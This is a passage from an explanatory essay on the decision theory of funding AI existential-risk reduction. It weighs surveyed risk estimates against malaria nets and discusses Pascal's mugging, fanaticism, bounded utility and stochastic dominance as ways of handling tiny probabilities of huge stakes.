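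The estimates depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band for people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about AI risk and who answered nearly the same question as the researchers. Among the well-known figures listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates run from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. Their agreement adds little evidence because, in his view, they probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys.

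How much this disagreement matters depends on N. If only people alive today count and r is 1%, the break-even value of p is about 0.31%. The median researcher's estimate is far above that, the median superforecaster's is barely above it, and the sceptical group's is below it. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the break-even value falls to one in four million. Even a p of 0.01% is 400 times that value, and a person could accept the sceptics' estimate of p without changing the verdict.

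### Are such estimates worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough to support such an estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid, which has also never happened, by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts using well-understood physics. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will control it.

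Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of small probabilities, because someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million can still have an excellent record. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and always reports it, and a second who knows the same probabilities but never reports anything below 1%. The first is better, but telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

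They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can add to the bias. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while overestimating a rare event brings only a small penalty.

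Narayanan and Kapoor see a resemblance to Pascal's Wager when people treat extinction as an unfathomably large loss, but they are just as worried about finite stakes. With billions of lives at risk, even a 1% chance could seem to justify stopping AI development, and they think a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a probability it cannot explain to them. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts, so their argument about legitimacy doesn't apply to a donor choosing between AI safety and nets. The donor still faces the practical difficulty. If p is one in a million and r is 1%, AI safety saves four times as many lives as nets when N is 10¹⁴. If only people alive today count, it saves about one three-thousandth as many.

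Some of the replies miss the main point. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they allow people to track who predicts AI progress accurately. But Narayanan and Kapoor already favour forecasts of AI milestones, and accuracy about milestones does not show that someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a much smaller one. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that the researcher survey has been criticised for non-response bias, the possibility that those who answer differ from those who don't. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Even a perfect sample, though, would only show what researchers believe.

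A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a better objection, that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a sound principle of government, but it gives no reason to think that p is low.

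Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what a policy would change, which a forecast of p does not show. It is also unclear what "nothing more is done" means for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that do as they are told. With climate change, one can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, because a donor can still ask what an extra $1 billion would add to existing efforts. Answering that requires an estimate of r, which no survey of p provides.

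### Ranges instead of single numbers

If the evidence doesn't support a single probability, a person can use a range, an approach philosophers call imprecise probability. The range includes every probability that the evidence leaves open. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. If AI safety has the higher expected value at some of these probabilities and nets at others, neither option is better, and the person may choose either.

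In 2000, Hájek examined what happens to Pascal's Wager when a range of probabilities replaces a single estimate. Every positive probability of an infinite reward gives the same verdict, so a range blocks the Wager only if it includes zero. A finite argument is easier to block, because the range only has to extend to both sides of the break-even point.

If the probability ranges from 0.12% to 20%, the estimates of the two groups who disagreed, and r stays at 1%, then $1 billion spent on AI safety saves between 96,000 and 16 million lives, counting only people alive today. Nets save 250,000, which falls within that range, so neither option is better. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, even the bottom of the range is 1.2 billion lives, so AI safety is clearly better. But r should have a range too. If it might be as low as one in a million, the bottom falls to 120,000 lives, fewer than nets save, and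 neither option is better.

Greaves and MacAskill don't believe that any reasonable range reaches as low as their sceptical case, but they admit that this is less clear than their claim that nobody should adopt the sceptical case as a single best estimate. This matters because a range can include numbers that a person thinks are unlikely to be right. A critic can therefore block the argument by showing that the evidence doesn't rule out a very low r, without having to argue that r is very low.

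People also tend to prefer bets with known odds. If drawing a red ball won a prize, many would choose an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture. This preference, known as ambiguity aversion, seems to favour nets, whose effects are much better measured. Greaves and MacAskill think it is irrational. They add that an ambiguity-averse altruist should care about uncertainty over how the world will go, not over their own contribution. The risk of extinction is already highly uncertain, and they see no reason why trying to reduce it should make it more uncertain.

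### Efforts that backfire

A range for r might also extend below zero, because an effort to reduce the risk from AI might increase it. This parallels one of the oldest objections to Pascal, that there are many possible gods and one of them might punish people who wager on another. In the case of AI, research that makes systems easier to control also makes them more useful, which could speed up their spread. If the most careful developers slow down, those who least appreciate the danger could take the lead.

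What counts, then, is the net change in probability. Suppose that a project has a 51% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 49% chance of adding 1% to it. The net r is

(0.51 × 1%) − (0.49 × 1%) = 0.02%.

With p at 0.1% and 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the project saves 20 million lives in expectation, eighty times as many as nets. If the two chances are swapped, it loses 20 million lives in expectation. With a larger N, a tiny positive r is enough to favor the project, but the harm is also greater if r is negative, so the verdict still depends on whether r is positive or negative.

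Greaves and MacAskill accept that the unforeseeable effects of everyday choices plausibly cancel out in expectation. They think AI safety is different because people fund it for an intended effect, and it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than harm. This argument is a reasonable starting point for research aimed directly at making AI safer, but it is less persuasive for policies whose effects depend on how rival companies and governments respond.

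They also consider people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without knowing how much science would matter. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the calculation can include a catch-all possibility for everything nobody has thought of. This preserves expected value theory, but someone still has to judge whether that possibility makes the effort look better or worse. When the foreseeable effects nearly cancel, that judgment can determine the sign of r.

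### Counting only people alive today

A case for reducing AI risk can also leave out future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They think the argument from future lives is unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minute reductions in risk. In their view, policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and voters could accept them.

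They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of fewer than nine billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Across 330 million Americans, the package would therefore save about 181,500 lives in expectation.

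US agencies value a life saved by what people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. Shulman and Thornley use this $7 million figure, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and get a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of $517 billion alone exceeds the cost.

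The verdict depends heavily on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They present this as a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but the figure is still a judgment about r, which is again the quantity with the least evidence behind it.

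AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion of the package. At the same valuation, the benefits would cover that cost if the spending lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, which is about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. On that estimate, the $10 billion would need to reduce this decade's AI risk by only about one part in 700.

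Passing this test is much easier than beating malaria nets, because the test values a life at $7 million, while nets save one for $4,000. Worldwide, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives in expectation. If the package costs the full $400 billion and saves five million lives, each life costs $80,000, twenty times as much as with nets. To match nets, the $10 billion spent on AI would have to save 2.5 million people, which means removing about 5% of this decade's AI risk. A government can therefore have good reason to spend far more on AI safety for the sake of its own citizens, even if a donor who counts only people alive today would do more good by buying nets.

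## Should a tiny probability count in full when the stakes are huge?

The calculations so far treat a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion lives as exactly as good as saving one life for certain. Weighing outcomes by their probability in this way seems reasonable at moderate odds, but at extreme odds it can make a person easy to exploit, which is the point of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced it in a 2007 blog post. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his version, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the listener hands over five dollars.

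### The mugger's offer

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over the next day. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every extra happy day equally, without limit. The mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which have an expected utility of

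10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days,

against one day for the wallet. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands it over.

The mugger wins because he gets Pascal to state a probability before hearing the prize. While they were discussing money, Pascal said that he would be much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, so a bigger promise was not always a better deal. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant, and names the prize only after Pascal answers. Once Pascal has settled on 10⁻¹⁶, any prize above 10¹⁶ days is large enough. Hájek also fixes the reward after the probabilities. Someone who maximises expected value is safe from such offers only if the probability they assign falls at least as fast as the prize grows. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, finds this assumption rather implausible.

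Nobody can choose the size of humanity's future in this way. The probabilities are also very different. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion could lower the risk from AI by 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred billion times the chance that Pascal gives the mugger. Bostrom's calculation, with 10⁵² lives and a reduction of 10⁻²⁰, is much closer to the mugger's case. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) is a sequel in which the mugger wants a pint of beer and needs no magic. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that everyday actions affect it, so stakes that nobody has invented can still be large enough to give such a chance great weight.

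Pascal's concession has a counterpart in the AI debate. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad objects to people who defend astronomical stakes by assigning a probability of about 1% to a disputed claim, such as that risk will soon fall, without offering new evidence for it. Being unable to rule out a claim is a reason not to give it a probability of zero, but it isn't a reason to choose 1% over one in a million.

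### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the thesis that even a tiny chance of a prize is better than a sure good if the prize is large enough. More precisely, for every finite good x and every probability q above zero, there is a finite good y such that getting y with probability q, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting x for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must accept this. If v(x) is the value of x, one can always find a y with

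v(y) > v(x)/q, so that q × v(y) > v(x).

If x is a million lives and q is 10⁻³⁰, any y above 10³⁶ lives is enough, and the estimate for a digital Milky Way is far higher, at 10⁴⁵ lives. Fanaticism implies that some prize would justify almost any risk, though not that such a prize is ever on offer. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) imagines a choice between hundreds of millions of years of prosperity for all life on Earth and a gamble with a one-in-a-googol chance of something even better. If the gamble fails, everyone dies at once. A fanatic has to take the gamble if the better future is good enough.

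### Fifty thousand trades

Most people would refuse to count a tiny probability in full, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is hard to refuse consistently. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years and only 0.1% less likely to work, then keeps offering further swaps on the same terms.

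| Trades accepted | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the person who accepts them all is almost certain to die that night. Someone who thinks the last ticket is the best accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who rejects one of the trades is timid, in their terms, because at that point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The remaining option is to hold that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

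Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity is much stranger than the ordinary caution it resembles. A timid person might hold that no number of extra lives could justify reducing a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to 9.9%. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of a win that saves 1,000 lives. The first change makes a win save 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred goes wrong and saves 999. This is surely better, since a win nearly always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. The second change makes a win normally save 100,000 lives, and 998 when it goes wrong. After a thousand such changes, a win normally saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody when it goes wrong, so the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. The timid person must either say that at least one of these changes was not an improvement or give up transitivity.

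The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses a similar series of trades to defend fanaticism. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, 9,999,999 trades lead from a small, certain good to a 0.00001% chance of an enormous one. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism but otherwise reason by expected value will judge similar gambles inconsistently.

### Ignoring small probabilities

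The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton would avoid the problem by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simplest version of this rule fails when every outcome is improbable. If a lottery has ten million tickets, each of which would save a different number of people if drawn, a threshold of one in a million excludes every outcome and leaves nothing to evaluate. Yoaav Isaacs objects that such rules conflict with dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is better in some cases and worse in none. If the cases in which it is better are all improbable, the rule ignores its advantage.

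Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting, in which a person sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a certain total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Tail discounting satisfies dominance, but Petra Kosonen shows that it leads to money pumps, which are series of choices that leave a person worse off than another series they could have chosen. Pietro Cibinel argues that ignoring small probabilities avoids fanaticism in general only if a person's preferences are circular.

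Tail discounting may also do little to weaken the case for reducing AI risk. As Tarsney points out, work on existential risk makes a small change to a probability that is not itself small. Suppose we ignore the worst 0.01% of outcomes. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, most of that probability is outside the ignored tail, and lowering it by 10⁻⁵ still counts in full. If the probability is 0.001%, we ignore the catastrophe entirely. The same rule excludes the best 0.01% of outcomes, which removes the largest estimates of future lives if their combined probability is below 0.01%. The argument must then be made with smaller estimates.

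Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a different reason for ignoring very small probabilities, which is that our evidence is often too coarse for us to tell them apart, so rounding them to zero can be sensible. This applies well to the mugger, since nothing about a man in a dark alley supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ over one of 10⁻³⁰.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

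A more orthodox way to reject fanaticism is to keep maximising expected utility but put a ceiling on utility. The mugger's offers then stop improving once the promised life is close to the ceiling. The drawback is that a person near the ceiling will refuse even a slight risk for any further gain. Beckstead and Thomas add that the distance to the ceiling can depend on events in distant places and times. A plan to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value if enough good things had happened in other galaxies long ago.

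A ceiling on utility can strengthen the case for reducing AI risk. Suppose utility is n/(n + 10¹²), where n is the number of people who ever live. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, which gives a utility of 0.09, and another 10¹⁴ would raise it to 0.99. If p is 0.1% and spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces it by 10⁻⁵, that spending has 4,000 times the expected value of spending the same amount on malaria nets without a ceiling, and about 39,000 times with this one. The ratio rises because the 250,000 people saved by nets will most likely live in a world that will have 10¹⁴ more lives anyway, where each extra life adds almost no utility. Other functions would give other ratios, but a ceiling lowers the value of the safe option as well as the unlikely one.

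### Why principles pull both ways

Fanatics have trouble of their own with gambles that have infinitely many possible outcomes. Toss a coin until it lands tails, and let the prize be 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The expected value is

(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore want to exchange any prize they win for another round, and will even pay to do so. They can predict this before the first toss, and they would do better by keeping the first prize than by always paying to replace it with another draw from the same gamble.

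Jeffrey Sanford Russell found that gambles with infinitely many outcomes also cause trouble for arguments in favour of fanaticism. Some plausible premises together imply fanaticism when gambles have finitely many outcomes, but they contradict one another when there are infinitely many. A defender of fanaticism can restrict the premises to finite cases, while a critic can take the contradiction as evidence that one of them is wrong even in those cases.

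In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes toward small probabilities. He rejects full fanaticism because of gambles like the coin toss. He also rejects the most general form of the opposite view, which holds that a sure improvement must always beat a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake.

He argues against that view by supposing that someone always prefers saving one extra life for certain to avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000. This person starts with 1,000 equally likely situations, in each of which 1,000 people survive. The first change adds one survivor to every situation and removes 1,000 from the first, and the person prefers the result. The same change is then made for the second situation, the third, and so on through all 1,000. Each situation has now gained 1,000 survivors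 and lost 1,000, so the person is back at the start after a thousand changes, each of which they preferred. (For the intermediate numbers to make sense, one can begin with a larger population.) If the probability threshold is smaller, the person still returns to the start, but after more changes.

Between these extremes, Tarsney allows people to cap utility or leave some of their preferences unsettled. Two rational people could therefore agree on every probability in the case for AI safety and still choose differently.

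### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney argues that this freedom is often smaller in practice than in theory. He relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that even cautious decision theories usually accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

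A gamble might save two people if a coin lands heads and kill one if it lands tails. It doesn't dominate doing nothing, which is certain to kill nobody. But people who care about the total value in the world are unsure how much value there is apart from their own choice. They don't know exactly how many people have lived, how good those lives were, how much animals matter or whether there is life elsewhere.

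For any level of total value, the gamble lifts the world to at least that level if the coin lands heads and the rest of the world falls short by no more than two lives. It drops the world below that level if the coin lands tails and the rest of the world exceeds it by less than one life. If the uncertainty is spread widely and smoothly enough, the world is about twice as likely to be in the two-life range as in the one-life range. The gamble then makes the world more likely to reach every level, so it dominates doing nothing, and even a cautious person should take it.

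In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney gives the example of someone who is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of 1,000 lives. This person has an option with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance, q, of saving several lives.

| Lives saved if the option succeeds | Higher expected value when q exceeds | Stochastically dominant when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
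| 2 | 0.25 | about 0.25226 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | about 0.0030 |

The two tests almost agree for the small prize, but for the large one, dominance requires a probability twelve times as high. The mechanism weakens because a long shot with probability q can raise the chance of reaching any particular level by at most q, however large the prize. Saving one life for certain raises that chance by the probability that the rest of the world falls short of the level by less than one life. If that probability is greater than q at any level, the long shot does not dominate.

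By Tarsney's rule of thumb for very large prizes, a long shot dominates a safe option only if its probability of success, q, exceeds the number of lives the safe option saves divided by the width of the middle half of the donor's uncertainty about the rest of the world. Bed nets save one life for $4,000. At Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $4,000 spent on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4 × 10⁻¹¹. AI safety then dominates only if the middle half of the donor's uncertainty spans more than 25 billion lives. If only one averted catastrophe in a hundred leads to an astronomically large future, it must span more than 2.5 trillion lives.

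Tarsney thinks that uncertainty about past human lives alone amounts to billions of lives, and that counting animals makes it much larger. When he compares public health with existential risk, his estimates of q fall on both sides of the threshold, but he thinks a careful analysis would very likely favour reducing the risk. He assumes that value adds up across all lives and that people can give precise probabilities. The argument therefore has less force for someone who thinks AI safety work might be anywhere from slightly harmful to very helpful.

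Tarsney's stochastic dominance approach also leaves room to resist more extreme demands. Any healthy-looking person has a minute chance of carrying a new germ that could wipe out humanity. With large enough stakes, maximising expected value might require everyone to wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney expects that stochastic dominance would not require this, because the chance of preventing extinction this way is too small relative to the burden.

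### Seat belts, helmets and single donors

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities in the case for the far future may not be small enough to cause the problem. People don't usually consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a cycle helmet to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion could reduce AI risk by one in 100,000, which is ten times as large. The EA Forum entry makes a similar comparison with voting.

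One can object that wearing a seat belt is a lifelong policy. Someone who makes 40,000 journeys, each with a one-in-a-million risk of death, faces a total risk of about 4%, which is worth reducing. Zhao defends expected value in a similar way in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise it consistently over a long series of decisions. This argument is weaker when even a lifetime of long shots will probably achieve nothing. If returns stayed constant, a society that spent $1 billion a year on AI safety for forty years would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 2,500. That is far below 4%, though governments do take precautions against risks this small.

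On the same figures, a single donor who gives $10,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one in ten billion, and giving that amount every year for forty years lowers it by one in 250 million. The comparison with seat belts therefore supports a large public programme better than it supports an individual donation.

Suppose that each of 100,000 donors has $10,000 and ignores any probability below one in a billion. They all buy nets and together save 250,000 people. They also give up a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which they would not have ignored if they had decided as a group. Rounding each donor's contribution down to zero is hard to justify here, because contributions of zero could not add up to one in 100,000.

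This is a reason to doubt fixed thresholds, but an individual donor still doesn't have the whole group's influence. If the other 99,999 donors will give regardless, the donor's choice changes the probability by one in ten billion, and the donor should use that figure. A government or large foundation that controls the full $1 billion can use one in 100,000.
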